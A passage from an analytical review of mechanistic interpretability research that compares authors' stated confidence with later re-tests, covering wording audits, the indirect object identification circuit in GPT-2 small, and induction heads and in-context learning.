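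The choice of rungs matters even more, because most of the headline figure results from the decision to treat "encodes", "represents" and similar words as counterfactual claims, which are on the top rung. In the original coding, 36 claims rested on methods of association and 150 on methods of intervention. None rested on top-rung methods, so every claim with a top-rung verb automatically had a gap.

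Joshi and colleagues don't keep to this decision themselves. In their checklist for helping researchers match claims to evidence, they give "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim of association. A researcher who trained a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" sentiment would pass the checklist, but the same sentence would be rated two rungs too high in the audit. They also put interchange interventions, a form of activation patching, under counterfactuals in the checklist but under intervention in the audit. Since specialists in causality placed "encodes" on both the top and bottom rungs in one paper, other authors probably haven't settled on a meaning either.

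Joshi and colleagues accept much of this. They write that nobody should cite the gap rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy, and one of their own examples supports this. A paper they leave anonymous claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm that a network had learned. Its wording was one or two rungs above what its methods strictly supported, but several groups have since replicated its findings.

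### Were the overstated claims more likely to fail?

Joshi and colleagues also looked for replications of each claim, so they could have checked, at least roughly, whether claims with gaps between wording and evidence fail to replicate more often than claims without. If they do, strong wording is a warning sign, but if the failure rates are equal, the gaps look more like a harmless convention. They report comparisons of the gap score with the type of paper, the location of the claim and the coder's confidence, but not with replication.

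Even this comparison would need careful reading. A team that patches the same heads and sees the same effect has replicated the result on rung 2. But calling those heads "the circuit" could still be wrong, because nobody has looked for another one. To find out whether strong wording was justified, researchers would need to test the strong reading itself, which repeating the original experiment usually doesn't do.

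Researchers have come closer to testing confidence for explanations written by a language model. OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to describe what activates each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and to score each description. They said a score above 0.8 meant that the description accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 descriptions that scored at least 0.8, a level only 0.6% of the neurons reached. The neurons activated on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of what activated the neurons.

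Huang and colleagues explain how a poor description could get a high score. For example, a neuron might activate on "2000" but be described as activating on "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring used ten passages per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Random passages rarely contain "2001", so the mistake would almost never lower the score. Huang and colleagues exposed such mistakes by writing sentences to fit each description. They also swapped neurons' values between inputs, as in activation patching, and found little or no evidence that the neurons affected behaviour in the way the descriptions implied.

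Among the 300 descriptions, those with higher scores did no better in the tests, with a correlation of −0.1. All the scores were between 0.8 and 1, though, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range. The scores also measured fit rather than probability, but anyone who read a score of 0.8 as a sign that the description was probably right would have been badly overconfident. It is not known how far this applies to claims that researchers make in their own words.

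### Assumptions that authors leave out

Lin and Liu borrow their standard from economics, where researchers who claim to have found a cause are expected to state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect supports the causal claim. For the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, Lin and Liu list three assumptions: the circuit includes every route the model uses for the task, patching does not activate routes that are normally inactive, and the difference in logits captures what matters about the behaviour.

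Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how the assumption about idle routes can fail when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. A layer's activations can differ between two prompts along a direction that has no effect on the rest of the network. Another direction could change the answer, but the activations along it are the same for both prompts, so it normally doesn't affect which of the two answers the model gives. If a researcher patches along a mixture of the two directions, the difference along the first changes the activations along the second. The answer then changes as though the researcher had found where the model stores the relevant information, but the patch has created a route that the model wasn't using.

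Lin and Liu first had one person code ten papers, then had two people code 30. The coders answered four questions about each paper.

| Question | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's κ) |
|---|---|---|
| What type of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper disclose its identification assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it say what would count against the claim? | 77% | 0.52 |
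| Does it offer a validation metric in place of identification? | 77% | 0.43 |

Cohen's κ corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance. On the last question, the coders would have agreed on about 60% of the papers by chance. They actually agreed on 77%, which is 43% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Both coders found that none of the 30 papers had a section devoted to identification assumptions. When Lin and Liu settled coding disagreements in the paper's favour, 19 of the 30 had used a metric such as faithfulness as a substitute for identification. When they settled them against the paper, 26 had. Under the favourable rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders made this substitution, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that researchers who use patching have learned some caution from published work on its illusions, such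 as that of Makelov and colleagues. With so few papers, this is only a plausible guess.

A more basic problem with the audit of 30 papers is that the coders read only the abstracts and a label for the area of research, so they couldn't tell whether a paper contained a particular section. Lin and Liu describe the absence of these sections as their most robust finding, but for these papers the coders established only that the abstracts didn't mention one. The finding is probably still true, because such sections are a custom of another discipline that Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt.

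Authors can also disclose their doubts under other headings. Wang and colleagues have no section on identification assumptions, but they have a passage on "Missing validations and caveats". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a prominent paper on sparse autoencoders, asks whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. It takes "an agnostic position" but adds that some of its results suggest features exist beyond individual models. A coder who saw only a summary of the paper would miss this reservation, even though it concerns exactly what Lin and Liu accuse such papers of taking for granted.

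Lin and Liu also misdescribe several of the papers in their original set of ten:

- They give the circuit of Wang and colleagues ten attention heads, but it has 26.
- They say that Bricken and colleagues studied GPT-2. The model was a much smaller transformer with a single layer.
- They describe Huang and colleagues as removing neurons and assuming that neurons were the right units to study. Huang and colleagues swapped the neurons' values between inputs, were testing other people's explanations, and ended by questioning whether neurons were the right units.
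- They attribute to Makelov and colleagues an assumption that the paper shows can fail, and list a co-author who did not write it.

Lin and Liu also unfairly fault Wang and colleagues for never engaging with the concern about parallel routes, which Makelov and colleagues raised in a paper published a year later. Wang and colleagues had found backup heads that take over when the main ones are removed, and had designed a test for missing components because of them. A narrower version of Lin and Liu's criticism still holds, because backup heads are different from the idle directions that Makelov and colleagues discovered.

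These errors cast doubt on the judgements about whether authors substituted one kind of evidence for another, because a coder has to understand an experiment to say what it supports. They don't affect the judgements about whether a paper has a section with a certain title. The audit by Joshi and colleagues is the better guide to how common strong wording is, even though it depends on language models.

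### What readers can infer from strong wording

The counts that Joshi and colleagues give show no sign that researchers save their strongest verbs for their strongest evidence. Of the 36 claims that rested only on observation, 23 (64%) used wording from the top rung, compared with between 42% and 51% of the 150 claims that rested on interventions. The difference could easily be due to chance or to the coder. Still, a policymaker who reads in an abstract that a model "represents" honesty can't tell from the verb whether anyone intervened on the model.

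Strong wording could therefore well mislead readers, particularly those outside the field, but it does not reliably show what an author believed. One author may write that a head "encodes" the country because she is almost certain that the model relies on it, while another may use the word as shorthand for a successful probe. Both audits would treat the two sentences alike. If the second author's head turned out to play no part in naming capitals, readers would have been misled, but the author might not have been surprised.

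## The indirect object identification circuit, re-tested

The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small is the most studied circuit in any language model, which makes it an unusually good case for comparing the original claims with what others later found. The circuit performs indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", who receives the drink, and not "John".

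Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigned probability to words that were not names. The circuit is meant to explain how the model ranks one name above the other, not why it predicts a name at all.

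### How the circuit works

Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit carries out a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, remove any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. It has 26 attention heads in seven classes. In the example about Mary and John, they do the following:

1. Two previous token heads copy information about each token to the token after it. The word after the first "John" then holds a record that "John" came just before.
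2. Three duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
3. Four induction heads produce the same signal by another route. They use the record from the previous token heads to find the word that followed the first "John".
4. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") bring the signal to the last token, "to". It makes the next heads attend less to "John".
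5. Three name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and copy the name to the output by raising its logit.
6. Two negative name mover heads also attend to names, but lower their logits.
7. Eight backup name mover heads normally do little of this work, but copy the name if researchers ablate the name mover heads.

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues used a technique they called path patching. They took one head's activity on a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it only on the route from that head to a chosen later component. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell sharply, the connection mattered. They first found the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on.

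The evidence is better for the name mover and S-inhibition heads than for the duplicate token and induction heads, whose roles Wang and colleagues did less to confirm. When a name mover head attends fully to a name, that name is among the five tokens the head promotes most over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues also separated the S-inhibition heads' signal about which name to avoid from their signal about that name's position. Reversing the position signal turned an average lead of 3.55 for the right name into a lead of 0.99 for the wrong one, while reversing the name signal only cut the right name's lead to 1.77.

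They also left the model's MLP layers in place throughout. These layers, the transformer's other main components, process information at each token without moving it between tokens. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of those layers together made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore cannot do the task by themselves.

### The 87% and the tests it left open

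The reported score of 87% compares two average logit differences. For each sentence, Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. The average difference was 3.56 in the full model, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. They then ablated every head outside the circuit, replacing its activity with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The average difference fell to 3.10, or odds of about 22 to 1. Dividing 3.10 by 3.56 gives 87%.

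This was the first of three criteria, faithfulness. The second was completeness, which Wang and colleagues tested by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, the two should still perform alike. The circuit and model did perform alike after the researchers removed random heads or a whole class of heads, but not after they removed combinations they had searched for as the most damaging. The worst combination left a gap of 3.09 between the two logit differences, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference. The third criterion was minimality, which requires every head in the circuit to matter. Each head passed, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

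Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it scored better on faithfulness than the circuit they were proposing. It did worse when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads, but both circuits did about equally badly when the researchers searched for damaging combinations. Readers of the whole paper would have learned that a circuit could score high on faithfulness and still leave out large parts of the mechanism.

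### The score depends on how researchers measure it

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders tested the circuit in several other ways, and first changed what they ablated. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of heads and connections, but had tested it by ablating whole heads. This let the remaining heads exchange information through connections outside the circuit, such as a direct one from a previous token head to a name mover head. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead, the score rose, with a median well over 100%.

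They found this concerning because the new test matched the original hypothesis more closely. A circuit that gives the right name a much larger lead than the model does does not reproduce the model's behaviour. The omitted connections must, on balance, reduce that lead.

Other changes lowered the score. Replacing each head's activity with activity from a single sentence, instead of an average over many, did so, although the effect was statistically clear only when whole heads were ablated. The circuit also specifies the token positions at which each head acts, and the original test took these into account. Scores were consistently lower when the ablation covered every position without distinguishing between them.

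The score also depended on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 6 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 4 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 3 out of 3.5, or 86%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 67% and 200%, which average 133%. Miller and colleagues found that calculating percentages first raised the score substantially on the real data. The score was also higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first, and it rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the replacement averages.

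Scores varied widely between sentences even when the method stayed the same. The middle half of the scores spanned up to about 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The outliers are not very informative, because the score divides the circuit's lead by the model's and becomes huge when the model's lead is tiny. For example, if the model's lead is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. The spread among ordinary sentences is more serious, because it suggests that the circuit matches the model on average partly by overshooting on some sentences and undershooting on others.

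None of this refutes the account of what the heads do. Some choices of method also change the question being tested. Replacing activations with zeros, for example, would destroy even the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test also has to include whatever makes the model expect a name. Miller and colleagues found the same dependence on method in tiny compiled models whose correct circuits are known. The 87% is accurate for one experiment, but it does not mean that the circuit omits only 13% of the mechanism.

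### When both names appear twice

The three-step algorithm outputs nothing if both names are repeated, because it removes both. Wang and colleagues noticed this and tested the model on passages with an extra sentence in the middle, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the middle sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

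This was a successful prediction from the circuit, although Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of such passages without it. However, the model still preferred the right name 77% of the time, and the algorithm cannot explain how. The researchers wrote that they did not fully understand what happened in these cases.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit itself on such passages. They added one or two more mentions of "Mary", for example by inserting "Mary was happy" before the part about the drink.

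| Mentions of "Mary" | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit | Original circuit's faithfulness | New circuit's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% | 77% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% | 78% |

The extra mentions reduced the full model's confidence in the right name but barely affected the circuit's. Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way it was tested. The researchers ablate every route into the heads that detect repetition except the one from the second "John", so the circuit cannot detect that "Mary" is also repeated. It therefore always suppresses "John" and appears to solve the task. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

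Nainani and colleagues then used path patching to see how the full model handles these passages. The model still used all 26 heads, and the researchers found no others with a comparable effect. They had to add ten connections for each extra "Mary", which brought the circuit's performance much closer to the model's. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well.

That description is fair for the heads but not for the algorithm. Once the circuit can detect both duplicates, some mechanism must determine which one to suppress. Nainani and colleagues found that the model does better when "Mary" comes first, and that one previous token head attends more to whichever name appears first, but they left the rest of the explanation to future work.

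The model does even better when the extra "Mary" is part of a place name, as in "John and Mary went to Mary Park". Across 128 sentence pairs that differed only in the park's name, using "Mary" lowered the average logit difference by just 0.23, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 94.5% of cases instead of 95.4%. The duplicate token heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as to a repeated subject, so detecting a duplicate is evidently not enough to suppress it. Without ablations, this comparison doesn't show where in the model the signal loses its effect.

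### Other versions of the task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the task more broadly, changing the number of people, the grammar or the kind of label that stood for a person while keeping the same relation between question and answer. For each of seven versions, an algorithm estimated how much every connection in the model contributed to the answer and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They then tested each circuit on other versions and counted a failure if it did worse than that version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

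In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of versions had circuits that transferred in both directions. In six pairs, one circuit worked on the other's version but not the reverse, and in the seventh, neither did. Results were only slightly better in two larger models, where circuits transferred both ways in three of 14 pairs.

These results do not directly test Wang and colleagues' circuit, because an algorithm found the circuits tested here afresh. Transfer in one direction might also mean that one version uses everything the other uses and a little more. The results are compatible with what Nainani and colleagues found, since the model could reuse the same heads while connecting them differently. But they count against assuming that a circuit found on one set of templates explains the task in general.

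Rai and colleagues also showed why a good score cannot justify that assumption. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box, and ran the algorithm on the mixture in an 8-billion-parameter model. It returned one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Circuits found on either task alone scored only 0.12 and −0.17 on the other. The combined circuit therefore contained two largely separate mechanisms, which could not be seen from its scores. The 15 original templates are far more alike than addition and boxes, but an average over them could hide smaller differences in the same way.

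### Where the model keeps the position signal

According to Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads mainly pass information to the name mover heads about which position to avoid. Makelov and colleagues tried to find the direction in the activations that carries this information using distributed alignment search, a training procedure that looks for the direction along which patching most changes the answer as intended. They searched in two places between the S-inhibition heads and the name mover heads: the MLP in layer 8, which the original work had found unimportant, and the list of activations at the last token, to which every component adds its output.

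They measured how much of the correct name's lead over the wrong name each patch removed. At 100%, the two names are level on average, and above 100%, the wrong name is ahead. They also repeated the patches after removing the part of each direction that the relevant later components cannot read. This should make no difference if the direction is genuine.

| What they patched | Share of lead removed | Answers flipped |
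|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unreadable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All activations at the last token after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found there | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unreadable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP appeared to carry nearly half of the effect, but patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect depended on activity that was not passed on to later parts of the model. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They concluded that the patch activated a pathway that the model normally doesn't use, and called the result an interpretability illusion.

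The direction at the last token passed the same checks. It was also close to the direction that the name mover heads' attention was most sensitive to, and the S-inhibition heads wrote to it. This supports a central step of the original circuit. Knowing the circuit also helped Makelov and colleagues recognise the misleading result, because it gave them a reason to distrust an MLP that seemed important.

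Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed the search procedure, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that such directions simply reflect how networks represent information, and that the test for illusions could reject a good explanation.

They made the second point with a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had used as an illustration. It takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second value plus the third, so it equals x. Given the input 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching the third value from a run on the input 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along an equal mixture of the first two values instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. The first two values together therefore seem to carry the input, even though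 the first has no connection to the output and the second is normally always 0.

Wu and colleagues applied the test for illusions to the third value, which both sides regarded as the genuine carrier. They removed the part of its direction that has no effect on the output, patched along the rest, and got 1.8 instead of 5, so by that standard the genuine direction would fail.

However, their calculation depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as the usual patching formula requires, gives an output of 5, and the genuine direction passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both reduce to it. The example is too simple to settle whether the test works on a real model. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that rotating the hidden values would swap the roles of the two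 directions.

The two groups also disagreed about how to grade partial effects in the MLP. Wu and colleagues concluded that the search had found nothing there, because the patch flipped only 4% of answers. They pointed out that a patch can halve a lead without changing any answers, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that consistently removes half the lead is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone. Neither group believed that the MLP normally carries the position signal.

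The two groups had a similar exchange about facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions that made a model give Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but the effect vanished when the unreadable part of each direction was removed. Wu and colleagues objected that each direction had been trained on a single pair of facts and would probably not work on any others.

When Wu and colleagues ran their own search on the original task, they also found the position signal at the last token after layer 8, where patching gave the intended answer about 70% of the time. Leaving out head 8.6 or 8.10 hurt this result more than leaving out any other head in the layer. Wang and colleagues had identified these two as the layer's S-inhibition heads.

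But the two heads together gave the intended answer less than 20% of the time, compared with about 48% for the layer's whole attention output. The most important name mover head could not supply the right name alone either, and the best result required up to 11 heads from its layer. Wu and colleagues concluded that the model processes this information in a very distributed way. Their measure is strict, because a head that moves the answer most of the way gets no credit, and Wang and colleagues had never said that one or two heads would be enough. Still, the results suggest that the boundary between heads inside and outside the circuit is less sharp than it appears in a diagram of 26 heads.

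### The heads that lower the right answer

Wang and colleagues did not know why two heads made the model less likely to predict the right name. They speculated that these heads might help the model "hedge", reducing its loss when it was wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of the two heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text instead of sentences about two people.

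They found that it mostly stops the model from repeating words. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love", and suppressing it makes the correct word, "war", more likely. In the original task, the name mover heads strongly predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head lowers its logit even though "Mary" is the correct answer.

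McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's role copy suppression explains by removing everything else the head did and measuring how far the model's predictions moved. The predictions moved 23.1% as far as they did when the head's direct effect was ablated completely, so copy suppression accounts for the other 76.9%. The head's weights are further evidence of copy suppression, since for 84.7% of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, attending to a token would make it one of the ten that the head suppresses most.

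McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly, and their percentage applies to only one of the two negative heads. But their account covers far more text than the original one, and it helps explain why the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads. Once the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, and their weaker suppression makes up for part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this provides 39% of the compensation. Most of the rest comes from a different mechanism, in which heads start promoting the right name.

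The speculation about hedging was therefore roughly right, since suppressing overconfident copying does improve the model's predictions overall. Wang and colleagues also hypothesised that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McDougall and colleagues found evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so at least the part of the compensation due to copy suppression does not seem to require it.

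### Claims and outcomes

Wang and colleagues had given warnings about most of what later researchers narrowed or reinterpreted. They called their explanation of the negative heads speculation, reported the combinations of heads on which their circuit failed, and published the first sentences that their algorithm could not handle. For this paper, the evidence favors the field's defenders, though critics can point to the 87%, which Wang and colleagues reported without warning that other reasonable methods would give very different figures. One unusually self-critical paper also cannot show that authors who reported fewer failures were equally careful.

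| Claim | Claim level | Stated strength | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small has heads that copy names and heads that steer them away from the repeated name | Existence | Flat, with several kinds of evidence | Held |
| The steering works mainly through the position of the repeated name | Effect on tested inputs | Flat | Held, though more heads share the work than the circuit suggests |
| The circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference | Effect on tested inputs | Flat, as a measurement | Narrowed to an average under one method of ablation |
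| The 26 heads include everything the model uses for the task | Completeness | Heavily hedged; the circuit failed the hardest test | Narrowed from the start; later tests found further omitted connections |
| The circuit finds the names, removes duplicates and outputs the one left | Generality | Stated as a claim, with an admitted gap for repeated names | Narrowed to sentences that repeat only one name |
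| The same circuit serves other versions of the task | Generality | Not claimed | Mixed: the same heads handle extra mentions of a name, but newly found circuits often fail to transfer |
| The negative heads help the model hedge | Meaning | Speculation | Reinterpreted as copy suppression, which partly bears out the guess |
| Heads compensate for one another because of dropout | Meaning | Hypothesis | Narrowed: copy suppression provides part of the compensation and also arises without dropout |
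| Knowing the circuit helps people find sentences that mislead the model | Practical use | Modest; people could have found them without it | Held, though later passages of the same kind misled the model less often |

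## Induction heads and in-context learning, re-tested

Four heads in the indirect object identification circuit are induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made the far broader claim that such heads might be the main reason language models get better at predicting a text as they process more of it. The Anthropic researchers also graded their own evidence for each kind of model they studied, so we can compare their stated confidence with what later tests found. Such grading is rare in interpretability research.

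### How an induction head works

Suppose a story has introduced Mr Dursley and later reaches "Mrs Durs". The model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so it should now predict "ley". Two heads in different layers can do this together:

1. At the first "ley", a previous token head leaves a record that "urs" came just before.
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in a later layer compares the current token with these records. The record at "ley" matches, so the head attends to "ley".
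3. The induction head copies "ley" to the output by raising its logit.

Researchers write this rule as [A][B]...[A] → [B]. The rule works for any A and B, so the model does not need to have memorised the pair. A standard model with only one layer cannot follow the rule, because the second head depends on the first head's output.

Tracing this mechanism in the weights of a large model is too complicated, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). A head can pass this test without using the mechanism above. The researchers had seen signs that some heads in GPT-2 do the same job using token positions.

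### The original claim and its grades

"In-context learning" has two meanings. Many researchers use it for few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several solved examples of a task and the model has to solve another. Olsson and colleagues used it for the fall in loss over the course of a text, where loss measures how badly the model predicts each token. Their score was the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. They preferred this measure because it didn't depend on a choice of tasks, but acknowledged that it could not isolate particular abilities.

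They hypothesised that induction heads, including some that match similar rather than identical tokens, produce most in-context learning in large models. They studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and gave six arguments:

1. Induction heads form during a short period early in training. In the same period, the in-context learning score jumps from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss.
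2. A change to the architecture that lets a single layer perform induction gives one-layer models the same jump, and makes it happen earlier in deeper models.
3. Ablating induction heads in small models greatly reduces in-context learning.
4. Some induction heads in the largest model also do more abstract things, such as attending to the matching word in another language during translation.
5. The mechanism, which the researchers had worked out in small models, should lower the loss at later tokens and could extend to abstract patterns.
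6. Small and large models look alike on all these measurements, so they probably work in the same way.

The researchers then graded the evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and that they contribute most of it. For small models with attention layers but no MLP layers, they graded the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models with MLP layers, they lowered the grade for the second claim to medium. They had no ablations for large models, where a full set would have taken a lot of compute, and they graded the evidence there as medium and largely correlational.

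They also explained how they could be wrong. At the time of the jump, a model might be learning to combine information across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. In large models, the other mechanisms might matter more. They thought their case was stronger for the time of the jump than for the end of training. Their wording was not always this careful. They called the evidence "preliminary and indirect" in the abstract, but in a heading they introduced arguments that induction heads "are the mechanism for the majority of in-context learning".

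### How much the simple account recovers

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 series of posts from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a test for explanations of this kind. Any explanation of a mechanism implies that some of the network's activity doesn't matter. For example, if an induction head finds its target using only the record of the previous token, then any other activity it receives for this purpose could come from an unrelated text without affecting the result. The researchers replace all the activity that should be irrelevant with activity from another text, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. If the explanation is correct and complete, the predictions should not get worse.

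The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this test to a model with two attention layers, no MLP layers and eight heads per layer. The researchers measured loss only after tokens where induction tends to help. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different text. They scored each explanation by how much of this 0.053 gap it recovered.

In the simple account, an induction head uses only the current token to decide what to search for, recognises its target only by the record from the previous token head, and copies only the target token itself. The researchers recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the gap when they tested these three claims separately, but only 35% when they tested them together. They then refined the account in several steps.

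| Explanation | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| The simple account | 35% |
| Also includes the average influence of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also lets the induction heads use information from the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads exactly as they are | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
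| Also includes some quirks of the previous token head, such as its behaviour around quotation marks | 89% |

The 91% is weaker support for a specific mechanism than the 86% or the 89%, because the researchers got it by leaving more of the model untouched.

The simple account is therefore badly incomplete, even in the kind of model for which Olsson and colleagues gave their highest grades. But those grades were about how much induction heads contribute, and the rise in loss from 0.160 to 0.213 confirms that they contribute. Olsson and colleagues had also mentioned that some induction heads match several preceding tokens instead of one.

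Redwood's researchers asked some of the original authors to guess how much the simple account would recover, and reported that the guesses were "roughly in the right ballpark". This is unusually direct evidence about calibration, and it suggests the authors knew their account was a simplification. But the evidence is informal, because the post doesn't include the guesses or the number of people who made them.

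An earlier test had supported the simple account more strongly. In a comment published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood described replacing heads' attention patterns with idealised ones in similar small models. Perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss caused by ablating the previous token head. A simple induction pattern recovered about 65% for the induction head, and allowing it to match two tokens in a row added another 10%. This test idealised only where the heads attended, whereas causal scrubbing also restricted the information they used. The score depended heavily on the method, as did the 87% for the indirect object identification circuit.

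### Function vector heads

Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model answers "Cairo". An induction head can't copy this answer, because "Cairo" doesn't appear in the prompt. Function vector heads could help, because they carry information about which task the examples illustrate, here naming capitals. To find them, researchers record a head's average output over many prompts for one task. They then insert this average into a prompt with shuffled example answers, which no longer show what the task is. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer.

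In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each kind, they took the top-scoring 2% of heads. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But in most models, each group also scored higher than about 90% of all heads on the other group's measure. Ablating the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry information about the task.

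Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model and tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating random heads, but less than ablating function vector heads. They then repeated the experiment but spared the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy. The difference between the two kinds of heads grew with the size of the model, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

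The results were different for the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with at least 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads changed this difference more than ablating function vector heads did, though the gap between the two effects was smaller in larger models. In the smallest models, ablating either kind of head had no more effect than ablating random heads.

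That last result seems to conflict with the grade of "strong, causal" for small models with MLP layers. Yin and Steinhardt may have underestimated the effect, because they did not ablate induction heads that were also among the top function vector heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that, on an artificial copying task, ablating the single best induction head had a clear effect in three small models from the OPT and Pythia families, but a weak or insignificant one in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage. Induction heads therefore seem to matter more in some families of small models than in others.

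### Tasks that copying can solve

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B and a model with 20 billion parameters, and found that induction heads are important for few-shot learning. One task was to label sequences of letters "Foo" if they alternated, like "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B got 91.3% right. Ablating the 1% of heads with the strongest prefix matching reduced its accuracy to 59.7%, and ablating 3% reduced it to 51.5%, close to chance. Ablating random heads from the same layers instead left it at 85.9% and 79.7%, respectively.

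Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude function vector heads from their ablations, so losing those heads may have caused some of the drop in accuracy. They also ran a more precise experiment that blocked only the heads' attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Accuracy fell to 65.3% when they did this to 1% of heads and to 58.7% when they did it to 3%, nearly as far as when they ablated the heads completely. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because a function vector head might use the same attention pattern to gather information about the task.

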